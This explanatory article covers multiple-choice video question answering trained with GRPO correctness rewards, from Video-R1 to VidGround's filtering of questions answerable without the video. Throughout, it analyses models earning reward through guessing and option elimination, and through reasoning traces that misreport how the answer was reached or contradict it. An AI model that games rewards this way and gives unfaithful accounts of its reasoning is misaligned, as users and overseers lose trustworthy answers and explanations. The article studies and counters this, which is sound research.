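# Guessing and shortcuts when video question answering is trained on multiple-choice correctness

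## Multiple-choice video questions and the correctness reward

In video question answering, an AI system receives a video and a question about it in ordinary language and returns an answer. Most current systems are video-language models, which combine a large language model with a vision encoder. The encoder is a network that turns images into tokens, the numerical units the language model also uses for text. After giving a model general training on images, video and text, many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The video questions in this stage are usually multiple-choice, and the score is usually a correctness reward, which is 1 if the chosen option matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The score does not depend on how the model arrived at the option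 or whether it used the video at all.

### What the model receives

The *Video R1 data* page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, shows one complete training item. The video is a YouTube clip, filed among clips of 30 to 60 seconds, and the question is "What appears on the screen in Russian during the missile's ascent?" The options are (A) a YouTube subscription notification, (B) a military command, (C) a warning message and (D) a weather update. The correct answer, or key, is A, and the three wrong options are called distractors.

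Software picks still frames from the clip and passes them to the model. *Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025), for which this item was prepared, allowed at most 16 frames during training, each of about 100,000 pixels (roughly 317 by 317). Spread evenly over the clip, 16 frames are two to four seconds apart, so the model can miss a pop-up that stays on the screen for one second. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL, also merges every two consecutive frames inside the vision encoder, as *TimeLens* (2025) explains, which leaves eight merged pairs for the language model. The question and options arrive as text, with an instruction to think aloud before answering and suggested phrases such as "let me think" and "wait". The model writes its reasoning, called the reasoning trace, between one pair of tags and a single letter as its answer between a second pair.

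Frame budgets have grown since then. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes tests at two frames per second with a maximum of 2,048 frames, and *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) gives the same maximum for training. Reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions sometimes still uses far fewer. In September 2026, *Video-HopChain* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used 24 frames per video to train the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on a standard pool of such questions. The number of frames matters because a model whose frames all miss the pop-up can still answer A, but only by relying on the text.

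### Why the questions have options

Grading a multiple-choice answer means comparing one letter with another. An open-ended question, which the model answers in its own words, is much harder to grade. The survey *Video-LMM Post-Training* (Tang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) lists exact matching for multiple choice and textual similarity for open answers, with a separate evaluator where similarity is inadequate. Video-R1's training set includes some open-ended questions, which Feng and colleagues score with ROUGE, a measure of the words and word sequences that two texts share. On the missile question, ROUGE would give a low score to the correct answer "a pop-up saying the viewer has subscribed", which shares almost no words with the key, and a high score to the wrong answer "A YouTube copyright notification", which shares three words out of four. An evaluator model would catch both errors, but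 it would have to read every response the trained model writes, and it also makes mistakes.

Feng and colleagues say they built most of their data from multiple-choice and numerical questions so that simple rules could compute the reward accurately. Ge, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-Hunyuan-Video-7B*, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent, give another reason to use questions with checkable answers. They wanted better video summaries, but fine-tuning on human-written summaries only raised a judge model's average mark on 140 short videos from 6.42 to 6.67 out of 10. The mark reached 6.99 when they first ran reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers and then fine-tuned on the summaries. Those questions included locating events in time as well as multiple choice, so the gain can't be attributed to multiple choice alone. In the full training run, they used 100,000 multiple-choice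 questions with a reward of either 1.0 or 0.0.

Another reason to train on multiple-choice questions was that public datasets already contained many of them, and scoring answers as 0 or 1 didn't require people to rank answers.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well a response can be expected to score. GRPO does without the second network and compares responses to the same question with one another. A training step on one question goes like this:

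1. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the question. Each response is a rollout, consisting of a reasoning trace and a final answer. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question; Video-R1 uses 8.
2. A program gives each rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. The program turns each reward into an advantage, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

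4. The update raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and in most versions a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose the correct answer is A, and six of eight rollouts choose A while two choose C. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each incorrect one gets about −1.73.

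Advantages are computed relative to the group, so when all eight rollouts on a question succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Reinforcement Learning Tuning for VideoLLMs* (2025) therefore describes a selection procedure that keeps the multiple-choice items a base model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. This is sensible for efficiency, but guessing also produces a mixture of right and wrong answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and that the rare exception in such a group gets an especially large advantage.

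Adding the same amount to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by the same factor, also leaves the formula's advantages unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues give 0.8 for a right answer and 0.2 for keeping to the required layout. Once every rollout in the group keeps to the layout, the advantages are exactly the same as with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, which is what matters most for shortcuts. If a trace misdescribes the clip but gives the right letter, training makes both the misdescription and the letter more probable. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a trained reward model that scores each reasoning step. On mathematics, with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this did better than scoring the outcome alone. Doing the same for video would require a judge that can check a sentence against the frames.

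In the same paper, reinforcement learning improved the 7-billion-parameter model's majority answer over many samples, but not the share of problems that at least one sample solved. The training seems to have made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already solve, without adding new abilities. If that holds for video, GRPO could reinforce a shortcut the model already has as readily as careful viewing. A shortcut here is a rule that finds the right option more often than chance without the viewing or reasoning the question was meant to require.

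Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written examples, usually comes before GRPO. Tang and colleagues describe it as a cold start that teaches the model how to lay out the trace and answer and keeps later training stable, and *VIDEOP2R* (2026) still treats this order as conventional. Other models write most of the examples. For their cold start, Ge and colleagues had a stronger model write traces for multiple-choice questions and kept those whose final answer was correct. This filter has the same weakness as the correctness reward, since it would keep a trace that reached the right letter through bad reasoning. The model can therefore learn from such traces before reinforcement learning begins.

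### Video-R1

Feng and colleagues released Video-R1 in March 2025 and described it as the first systematic attempt to apply DeepSeek-R1's training method to video. DeepSeek-R1 is a language model whose reasoning had improved markedly when it was trained with simple rule-based rewards. Video-R1 is built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Nguyen and colleagues present several later systems as extensions of Video-R1.

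Feng and colleagues used two training sets. Video-R1-260k, for reinforcement learning, has about 116,000 video questions and a larger number of questions about still images, such as charts, geometry, printed text and spatial puzzles. They included the images because video questions that demand real reasoning were scarce. To make Video-R1-COT-165k, for supervised fine-tuning, they had the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL write traces for the items in the larger set, then used rules to filter out low-quality and inconsistent ones. The missile question and its trace come from this second set. The project's data page on Hugging Face lists five sources for the videos: LLaVA-Video-178K, NExT-QA, PerceptionTest, STAR and CLEVRER. The pool of 105,993 multiple-choice questions that Nguyen and colleagues used eighteen months later draws on the same five, so any flaw in these questions could affect both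 projects.

A right answer earns the correctness reward, and correct use of the tags earns a format reward. A right answer in a response of 320 to 512 tokens earns a further 0.1, to discourage reasoning that is too short or too long. This bonus is small next to a reward of 1, but dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge its effect. If all eight rollouts are right and four fall within the length range, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, the same as if the others had answered wrongly.

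The last part is the one that gave the method its name, T-GRPO, with T for temporal. Feng and colleagues worried that a model would answer from a single frame and ignore the order of events. For each video question they therefore generate eight rollouts from the frames in order and four more from the same frames shuffled. If $p$ is the share of right answers with ordered frames and $\tilde p$ the share with shuffled frames, each right answer in the ordered group earns an extra 0.3 whenever

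$$p > 0.8\,\tilde p$$

The condition is lenient. A model that is right half the time on both ordered and shuffled frames meets it, and so does one that gets seven out of eight right on ordered frames and four out of four on shuffled ones. Every right answer in the group also gets the same 0.3 bonus, and a group of 1.3s and 0s has exactly the same advantages as a group of 1s and 0s. Under the published formula, the bonus can therefore affect training only by changing how much correctness counts relative to the format and length rewards. Even so, a version trained with ordinary GRPO scored lower than Video-R1 on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 2.9 points at 16 frames. Feng and colleagues report one score per version and no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the bonus.

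Their main scores, in per cent and with 64 frames at test time, were these:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted to reason | After supervised fine-tuning | Video-R1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial reasoning) | 31.4 | 34.8 | 37.1 |
| VideoMMMU (expert knowledge) | 50.4 | 49.4 | 52.4 |
| MMVU (expert knowledge, multiple choice) | 60.0 | 61.6 | 63.8 |
| MVBench (general) | 59.2 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
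| TempCompass (general) | 72.9 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
| VideoMME (general) | 59.6 | 58.8 | 61.4 |

Video-R1's reinforcement learning took only 1,000 steps, about 15 hours on up to eight graphics processors, and the model beat GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, which scored 34.0 on VSI-Bench. Feng and colleagues presented the work at the NeurIPS conference later that year. Newer models have since surpassed its scores. Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2026 that Qwen3-VL-8B scores 64.0 on VideoMME and 63.5 on VideoMMMU before their training, and 69.2 and 67.5 after it. Base models, data and computing power all differ, so the gap reflects Video-R1's age more than the quality of its training method.

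### Four routes to the letter A

Whoever wrote the missile question presumably intended the model to find the pop-up in one of the frames, read the Russian words for "you are subscribed", recognise a YouTube notification and pick A. The trace in the dataset describes these steps.

A model can also write the right answer, A, by a lucky guess, meaning that neither the video nor any other information available to the model supports the answer. With four options, a random guess is right one time in four.

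Option elimination, a shortcut that finds the answer by discarding implausible options, falls between these. A weather update would be odd during a missile launch, and a military command is unlikely to appear on screen in a public video. Guessing between the two remaining options is right half the time. The wording may give a further hint, because A is the only option that names a particular service, and such details tend to come from someone describing a real clip. A model can do all of this without seeing the video, and Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which models answered a large share of questions about long videos from text alone.

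In the fourth case, the trace contradicts the answer. The model might write that the pop-up is a warning message, conclude that the answer is C, and then put A between the answer tags. The grading program finds A in the tags and awards 1.

All four routes earn the same correctness reward, and the trace does not reliably show which one a model took. In the dataset's trace, the statement that the notification is "not a military command, a warning message, or a weather update" comes after the notification has been identified, as a check. But a model that had eliminated those options first and then invented the pop-up to fit the remaining answer could write the same sentences.

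### Consistency, faithfulness and dependence on the video

Critics of the correctness reward often conflate three properties that need different tests. One is trace-answer consistency, which means that the final answer is the one the trace supports. A reader can check this from the text alone, without the video or the answer key, though studies differ in how they do so. Consistency does not require the trace to be true. In one trace printed by Feng and colleagues, the answer follows from the reasoning, but part of the physics is wrong. The trace, about which of three filmed events loses energy, treats scattering billiard balls and bowling pins as conserving kinetic energy, which real collisions of that kind do not quite do. It then concludes that a car crash is the only event that loses energy and gives the matching letter.

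A faithful trace reflects what determined the answer, so consistency with the answer is necessary but not sufficient. If the model chose A because the distractors looked implausible and then wrote an account of a Russian pop-up, the trace agrees with the answer but misreports its cause. Reading the trace more closely will not reveal this, because the evidence lies in how the model reached the answer. One of Feng and colleagues' own measurements has the same problem. They used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to judge whether responses to time-dependent questions engaged with time or sequence. It classified 75.0% of Video-R1's responses as doing so, against 60.2% for the version trained with ordinary GRPO. Because the judge's instructions concern only the content of the response, the figures show that Video-R1's traces refer to time more often, but not whether the order of the frames determined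 the answers.

Dependence on the video is a property of the answer, so testing it doesn't require a trace. The simplest test is to measure blind accuracy, the accuracy when the model gets only the question and options. Shuffling the frames is a narrower test, because a shuffled clip still contains the pop-up. A model's trace can be consistent and faithful even if the video played no part in its answer. This happens if the model writes that a weather update and a military command make no sense here and that A is the better of the remaining options, and that is how it chose. A model may also pick A because of the pop-up in the frames while its trace supports C, in which case the answer depends on the video but the trace is neither consistent nor faithful.

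## What a guess earns: a worked example

Suppose none of the frames from the missile clip shows the pop-up, and the model picks one of the four letters at random in each of eight rollouts. The chance that all eight are wrong is $0.75^8$, or about 0.10, and the chance that all eight are right is negligible. About 90% of these groups of eight therefore contain both right and wrong answers, and GRPO updates the model on them.

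The likeliest result is two right answers out of eight. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. For rewards of 0 and 1, with a share $p$ of the group right, the general formula is

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Both *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derive this result, and the second also points out that the upward and downward pushes in a group always balance. In this example, two correct rollouts at +1.73 each balance six wrong ones at −0.58 each. If a lucky guess were the only correct rollout among the eight, it would get +2.65.

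Now suppose the model rules out the weather update and the military command and guesses between the other two options. More than 99% of groups are now mixed. In the most likely mixed group, four rollouts are right, with an advantage of +1 each, and four are wrong, with −1 each. Each correct guess gets a smaller advantage than before, but there are twice as many correct guesses.

### Luck averages out, but a shortcut does not

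If the trace has no bearing on whether the answer is right, its expected advantage is zero, because the advantages in a group add up to zero and every rollout is equally likely to guess correctly. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a reward decided by a coin flip. If a phrase appears in one rollout for each of 1,000 guessed questions, its average advantage will typically be within about 0.03 of zero.

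The correct answer to the missile question is always A, so training makes the letter A more likely on that question even when every rollout is a guess. If correct answers are spread evenly across the letters in the dataset, this doesn't create a general preference for A, but a model trained on the same question several times could memorise the answer.

In *VideoAuto-R1*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) tested Video-R1 and two other models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on real video questions, with and without a reasoning trace. Video-R1 scored 64.3% on VideoMME with a trace and 64.6% without one. On VideoMMMU, which has more mathematics and science, the trace helped slightly, raising the score from 51.4% to 52.4%. These averages could hide traces that help on some questions and hurt on others. Still, the scores suggest that much of the text GRPO reinforces along with a right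 answer had little to do with finding it.

Guessing can do harm even when its expected advantage is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the average squared advantage 1 in every mixed group, so a group of pure guesses gets advantages as large as a group in which the correct rollouts used details in the video that the others missed. Chen and colleagues also show that GRPO's clipping rule makes a model's outputs less varied under random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards even raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

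GRPO repeatedly reinforces a shortcut that beats chance. Suppose four of the eight rollouts eliminate two options before guessing and the other four guess among all four options. In a typical group, two of the rollouts that eliminate options and one of the others are right. The average advantage is then about +0.26 for the rollouts that eliminate options and −0.26 for the others, and this difference doesn't shrink as the number of questions grows. It disappears only when every rollout eliminates options, because GRPO then has nothing to compare elimination with.

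The same reasoning applies to a group in which some rollouts use the video and others use a shortcut. If the correctness reward is supposed to pay for viewing, a right answer from a shortcut is a false positive. Gupta and Joshi make the equivalent point about right answers reached through flawed steps. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the expected gap in advantage between good and bad responses under an imperfect grader. In this setting, with $a_v$ the accuracy of viewing, $a_s$ the accuracy of the shortcut and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, the gap is

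$$\frac{a_v - a_s}{\sigma}$$

For large groups split evenly between the two, it comes out like this:

| Viewing is right | Shortcut is right | Advantage of viewing over the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% (blind guess) | +1.31 |
| 90% | 50% (two options eliminated) | +0.87 |
| 90% | 90% (the text gives the answer away) | 0 |
| 45% (too few frames) | 50% (two options eliminated) | −0.10 |

In the last row training moves the model away from the video, although every reward matches the answer key.

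*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic reward errors on arithmetic problems with Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result, while systematic false positives did lasting damage. One grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every answer, and accuracy stopped improving. Another accepted any response containing the word "python". The models began writing fake program output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Option elimination is closer to the first case, since it doesn't conflict with choosing the right letter. Once elimination works on nearly every rollout, the group no longer contains the wrong answers that would give careful viewing an advantage.

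### Why a penalty for wrong answers changes nothing

Some exams discourage guessing by subtracting marks for wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer now scores −1 instead of 0. With two right and six wrong, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87. A right answer gets (1 + 0.5)/0.87, or about +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.58, exactly as before. A penalty of 10 gives the same result.

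The penalty only shifts and rescales the rewards, which leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Any reward with two values, the higher one for a right answer, can be written as $r' = ar + b$, where $r$ is 0 or 1 and $a$ is positive. The mean becomes $a\,\mathrm{mean}(r) + b$ and the standard deviation $a\,\mathrm{std}(r)$, so

$$\frac{r' - \mathrm{mean}(r')}{\mathrm{std}(r')} = \frac{a\,(r - \mathrm{mean}(r))}{a\,\mathrm{std}(r)} = A$$

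Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. In these variants, a penalty of 1 for wrong answers doubles the advantages, from +0.75 and −0.25 to +1.5 and −0.5. The update on that question gets larger, but the advantage of a lucky guess is still three times the size of an unlucky one's. A penalty works on an exam because students can leave a question blank, which a model that must give a letter can't do.

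Tan, Tian and colleagues (2026) encountered this cancellation in *Video-ToC*. They wanted right answers to count for more on questions that need reasoning. Their base model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, first answered each question eight times without reasoning. If it was right $\alpha$ times, a right answer during training would earn $e^{-\alpha/8}$, which ranges from 1 for a question it never got right to 0.37 for one it always got right. Within a group, the reward still has only two values, and Tan and colleagues show algebraically that the factor cancels out. They therefore compute the advantage first and then multiply it by the factor.

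With 16 frames per video, the weighted version scored 66.1% on MMVU, 65.0% on MVBench and 58.6% on VideoMME. An unweighted version scored 65.6%, 64.2% and 57.6%. Each version has one score per benchmark, so these gains of 0.5 to 1.0 points may partly reflect chance.

The weighting doesn't separate reasoning from luck, because all eight rollouts on a question get the same factor. It can give more weight to questions on which the model is guessing. A question with two right answers out of eight, the most likely result of blind guessing among four options, gets a weight of 0.78, against 0.47 for a question with six. Tan and colleagues also removed questions that were too easy or too hard, which in practice kept those with two to six right answers out of eight. If the model guesses blindly on a four-option question, the question has about a 63% chance of passing this filter. If the model can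 eliminate two wrong options and guesses between the other two, the chance is about 93%.

### When the model may abstain

The model can now give a fifth response, "I can't tell", which earns a fixed reward $b$. A blind guess among four options earns 0.25 on average. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out the expected advantages when training subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In every group that contains both abstentions and blind guesses, the response with the higher average reward has the higher expected advantage. With four of each, setting $b$ to 0.30 gives each abstention an expected advantage of +0.025 and each guess −0.025. Setting $b$ to 0.20 reverses the signs.

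Eliminating two options raises the expected reward for a guess to 0.5, so a reward of 0.30 for abstaining no longer discourages guessing. A reward of 0.6 would, but it would also discourage answers from a model that had watched the clip and was right 55% of the time. Rewarding abstention filters answers by how likely they are to be right, whether that likelihood comes from the video or the wording of the options.

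Penalties also have an effect once the model can abstain, because there are then three possible rewards. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Abstaining is therefore better than a blind guess among four options when the penalty exceeds one third, and better than a guess between two options when it exceeds 1.

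*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when answers become rare in standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation erases the penalty the designer chose. If seven rollouts abstain and one answers, the lone answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. Training then favours answering only if the answer is right more than half the time. If abstaining earns a reward of 0.1, a blind guess earns more on average, but as the only answer in its group it gets an average advantage of −1.32.

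Experiments on text questions show that models can learn to answer almost everything or to abstain almost always. In *TruthRL* (2025), abstention fell almost to zero when wrong answers and abstentions received the same score, but survived when correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers scored +1, 0 and −1. But *KARL* (2026) describes models that were trained with those same three scores, abstained too much early on and never recovered. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of trivia questions chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. Within ten training steps in all three runs, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 on a set of questions it still got right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. They recommend making the model answer every question during training, training a confidence estimate separately, and letting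 the model abstain only once it is in use.

Viewing can improve with practice but blind guessing can't, a difference that a reward for abstaining might exploit. On a logic task with a 3-billion-parameter model, Bottman and Oblomkov compared attempts graded by a checker with attempts rewarded at random, at the model's initial success rate. In nine matched pairs of runs, the safe response earned more than an attempt at the start. In five of the nine runs with a checker, the model kept making attempts because they improved before it had stopped trying. In all nine runs with random rewards, it stopped making attempts. Blind guessing resembles the random-reward case because practice can't make it right more than a quarter of the time. If the reward for abstaining is slightly above viewing's initial accuracy, viewing might still have time to improve enough to earn more than abstaining. None of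 these experiments used video.

### The fallback in VideoAuto-R1

Liu and colleagues use a related reward for video. Their model answers, writes a reasoning trace, and then answers again. At inference, it stops after the first answer if its confidence is high enough, so its responses average 44 tokens, compared with 149 for a model that always reasons. If it can't answer immediately, it may write "Let's analyze the problem step by step" in place of the first answer. This fallback earns a bonus of 0.3 if the second answer is right.

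A right first answer earns 0.9 and a right second answer 1.1. Leaving out the reward for correct layout, which is the same in every case, the totals are:

| First answer | Second answer | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Fallback | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Fallback | Right | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Right | Right | 2.0 | 2.0 |

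The bonus therefore rewards postponing an answer only if the later answer is right. A blind first guess among four options adds 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.225, to the expected reward. The fallback adds 0.3 times the chance that the second answer is right, so it adds more only if that chance is above 75%. If the model first eliminates two options, a first guess adds 0.45, which is more than the fallback's maximum of 0.3. With ten options, a blind guess adds only 0.09, so the fallback adds more if the second answer has more than a 30% chance of being right. This fits Liu and colleagues' remark that the bonus helps most on mathematical and symbol-heavy questions, where early guesses are usually wrong.

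There is no fallback for the second answer. A model that has seen nothing useful averages 0.5 if it guesses both times, but only 0.35 if it uses the fallback and then guesses.

In the ablation on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, adding the bonus raised VideoMME from 66.0% to 67.3% and VideoMMMU from 56.4% to 58.6%. On MVP, which pairs similar videos with the same question but opposite answers and requires both to be right, the score rose from 37.2% to 39.4%. Charades-STA, a test of locating events in time, rose from 59.1 to 60.0. With weights of 0.8 and 1.2 for the two answers, the gains were smaller, between 0.5 and 1.0 points. The ablation measures accuracy, not how often the model guessed first. Fewer lucky guesses can't explain the gain on Charades-STA, because it has no answer options.

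## VidGround: removing questions that can be answered without the video

Changing the reward does not remove questions whose wording gives the answer away. In *Watch Before You Answer* (April 2026), Zhang, Hwang and colleagues tried removing such questions before training. They tested GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller commercial models, on every item in Video-R1-260k, the dataset used for Video-R1's reinforcement learning, without showing it the videos or images. It answered 81,361 of the 263,071 items correctly, or 30.9%. Their method, VidGround, discards those items and trains with GRPO on the other 181,710.

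### Four kinds of cue

Zhang and colleagues sort correct answers given without the video into four types. In the first, the wording hints at the answer. A model asked how a cookie changes after someone decorates it can pick "It becomes more colorful" because decorating usually adds colour. An unusually specific option can also hint at the answer. In one VideoMME question, the options include "under a car" and "in a factory", and the correct one is the back of a Spider-Man with four robotic arms. In the second type, the model uses outside knowledge, such as the fact that people climbing down a cliff usually hold on to a rope.

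The third type is option elimination. For the question "In which direction is the person pouring the cooking oil?", the options are into the sink, onto the floor, onto the counter and into the wok. The first three describe waste or an accident, so a model can choose the wok without seeing the clip. If the distractors were a saucepan, a bowl and a jug, the question would be much harder to answer without the video. Elimination would fail on a clip of someone tipping used oil down the sink, but such clips are probably rare among cooking videos, so a model that eliminates options this way will keep earning the correctness reward.

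In the fourth type, the model's answer relies on a made-up but plausible scene that happens to match the video. For example, when asked what a cat is doing, the model answers that the cat is grooming itself. Cats often groom themselves, so this guess may well beat chance, but it is close to luck, and the scheme has no category for luck.

### Blind accuracy and chance

Zhang and colleagues also gave 17 models the questions, but not the videos, from three video benchmarks. The last column of this table shows the VideoMME score corrected for chance. All figures are percentages.

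| Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU | VideoMME, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.2 | 29.8 | 48.6 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.2 | 37.9 | 53.3 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 | 30.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 | 35.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 | 44.3 |

The correction assumes that the model can work out the answer to a share $k$ of the questions from the text and guesses at random on the rest. If $a$ is its blind accuracy and $c$ the accuracy of random choice, then $a = k + (1-k)c$, and

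$$k = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on VideoMME, this gives (0.582 − 0.25)/0.75, or 44.3%. Zhang and colleagues say that text alone is enough for 40% to 60% of the questions in popular benchmarks, but that range includes questions answered correctly by lucky guesses.

The corrected figure of 26.9% can also understate the problem, because it is calculated as if GPT-5-mini either knew the answer or guessed among all four options. The model would also score 45.2% if it could rule out two wrong options on 81% of the questions, guessing between the other two, and guessed among all four on the rest. The share of questions with some usable cue could therefore be much larger.

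Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 41.4% on VideoMME without the video when they told it to make its best guess. VideoMME's designers had reported a score below 15% and took this as evidence that their questions required the video. That score was below the 25% expected from random guessing, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model had mostly been refusing to answer. Their figure of 47.0% for GPT-4o is close to the 46.6% that Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*.

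### One blind answer per question

GPT-5-mini answered each training question only once, so VidGround also discards questions that GPT-5-mini got right by luck. *VAttnPO* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 168,460 multiple-choice items from the same dataset for training, which suggests that about 64% of the dataset is multiple-choice. If all of GPT-5-mini's correct answers were to those items, and each item had four options, the same correction implies that about 29,000 of the 81,361 discarded questions, more than a third, were lucky guesses. The estimate would be higher if some of the correct answers were to questions without options, and lower if some questions had a fifth option.

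Losing good questions does little harm when so many remain. Keeping questions with a partial shortcut is probably worse. For example, if GPT-5-mini can eliminate only two of the missile question's options, VidGround keeps the question half the time. GRPO can keep reinforcing elimination on such questions, whereas the cooking-oil question provides no training signal once every rollout chooses the wok.

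Other filters use repeated trials. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, discard a question only if the model answers it correctly three times out of three, with the options in a new order each time. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, requires at least five correct answers out of eight. If the trials are independent, the chances of discarding a four-option question are:

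| Rule for discarding | Blind guess | Two options eliminated | Shortcut right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right once out of once | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Right three times out of three | 1.6% | 12.5% | 73% |
| Right at least five times out of eight | 2.7% | 36% | 99.5% |

The stricter rules discard far fewer questions because of lucky guesses, but they keep more of the questions on which elimination leaves two options. Using several models also helps because one model may miss a cue that others find. *RevisitQA* (2026) discards a question if at least four of five video models answer it correctly without the video, which happens by chance 4.5% of the time with its three main options. *OmniReasoner* (2026) discards only questions that a model answers correctly with high confidence without the video. It also tries to prevent some shortcuts by telling the model that writes the options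 to match their length and level of detail.

A filter based on one model may also leave in questions that a stronger model can guess. Ovcharov tested this on 11,990 questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges, showing models only the four answer options. After he removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer this way, Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. The gap may be smaller for video, because the options in this examination are complete statements of law that an expert might recognise as true or false.

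### Checks with other models and option orders

Zhang and colleagues checked their selection with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they planned to train. Qwen passed a multiple-choice question if it answered correctly with the options in two different orders, and any other question if it answered correctly at least once in ten attempts. It failed 85% of the questions GPT-5-mini had missed, which the researchers take as confirmation that those questions need the video. But Qwen failed 75.5% of the whole dataset, so it would be expected to fail about 75% of those questions even if the two models' failures were unrelated.

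The remaining 15% is 26,850 questions that VidGround keeps even though Qwen, the model being trained, could already answer them without the video. Qwen answered 64,419 questions this way in total, so GPT-5-mini missed 42% of them. Some of Qwen's correct answers were lucky guesses, since random guessing would be right in both orders one time in sixteen.

VidGround also rotated the answer options for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave the same answer 97% of the time. This makes it unlikely that Gemini was choosing by position, but the filter used GPT-5-mini with only one option order. A model can also choose the same plausible-looking option in every order and be right by luck.

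In another test, Qwen answered each question ten times without the video or image. It was right at least once on 74.5% of the video questions and 33.4% of the image questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect the rate is higher for video questions because language models write so many of them. The 74.5% is weak evidence of shortcuts because ten independent random guesses among four options would include a right one 94% of the time. Qwen was right all ten times on 7.1% of the video questions. Independent random guessing would almost never produce this result, but consistently favoring one answer letter could.

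### The training experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on the filtered questions for 700 steps, with 16 frames per video, eight rollouts per question and Video-R1's extra rewards for frame order and length. They compared it with a model they describe as trained with GRPO on all 263,071 items. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Frames at test time | Training data | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU | Average |
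|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | None (base model) | 58.2 | 45.0 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| 16 | Full | 56.9 | 44.7 | 54.5 | 52.0 |
| 16 | Filtered | 58.7 | 47.4 | 64.2 | 56.8 |
| 32 | None (base model) | 60.7 | 45.4 | 62.3 | 56.1 |
| 32 | Full | 60.2 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| 32 | Filtered | 61.5 | 48.3 | 65.8 | 58.5 |
| 64 | None (base model) | 62.3 | 46.6 | 62.6 | 57.2 |
| 64 | Full | 61.2 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 53.3 |
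| 64 | Filtered | 63.4 | 49.4 | 65.6 | 59.5 |

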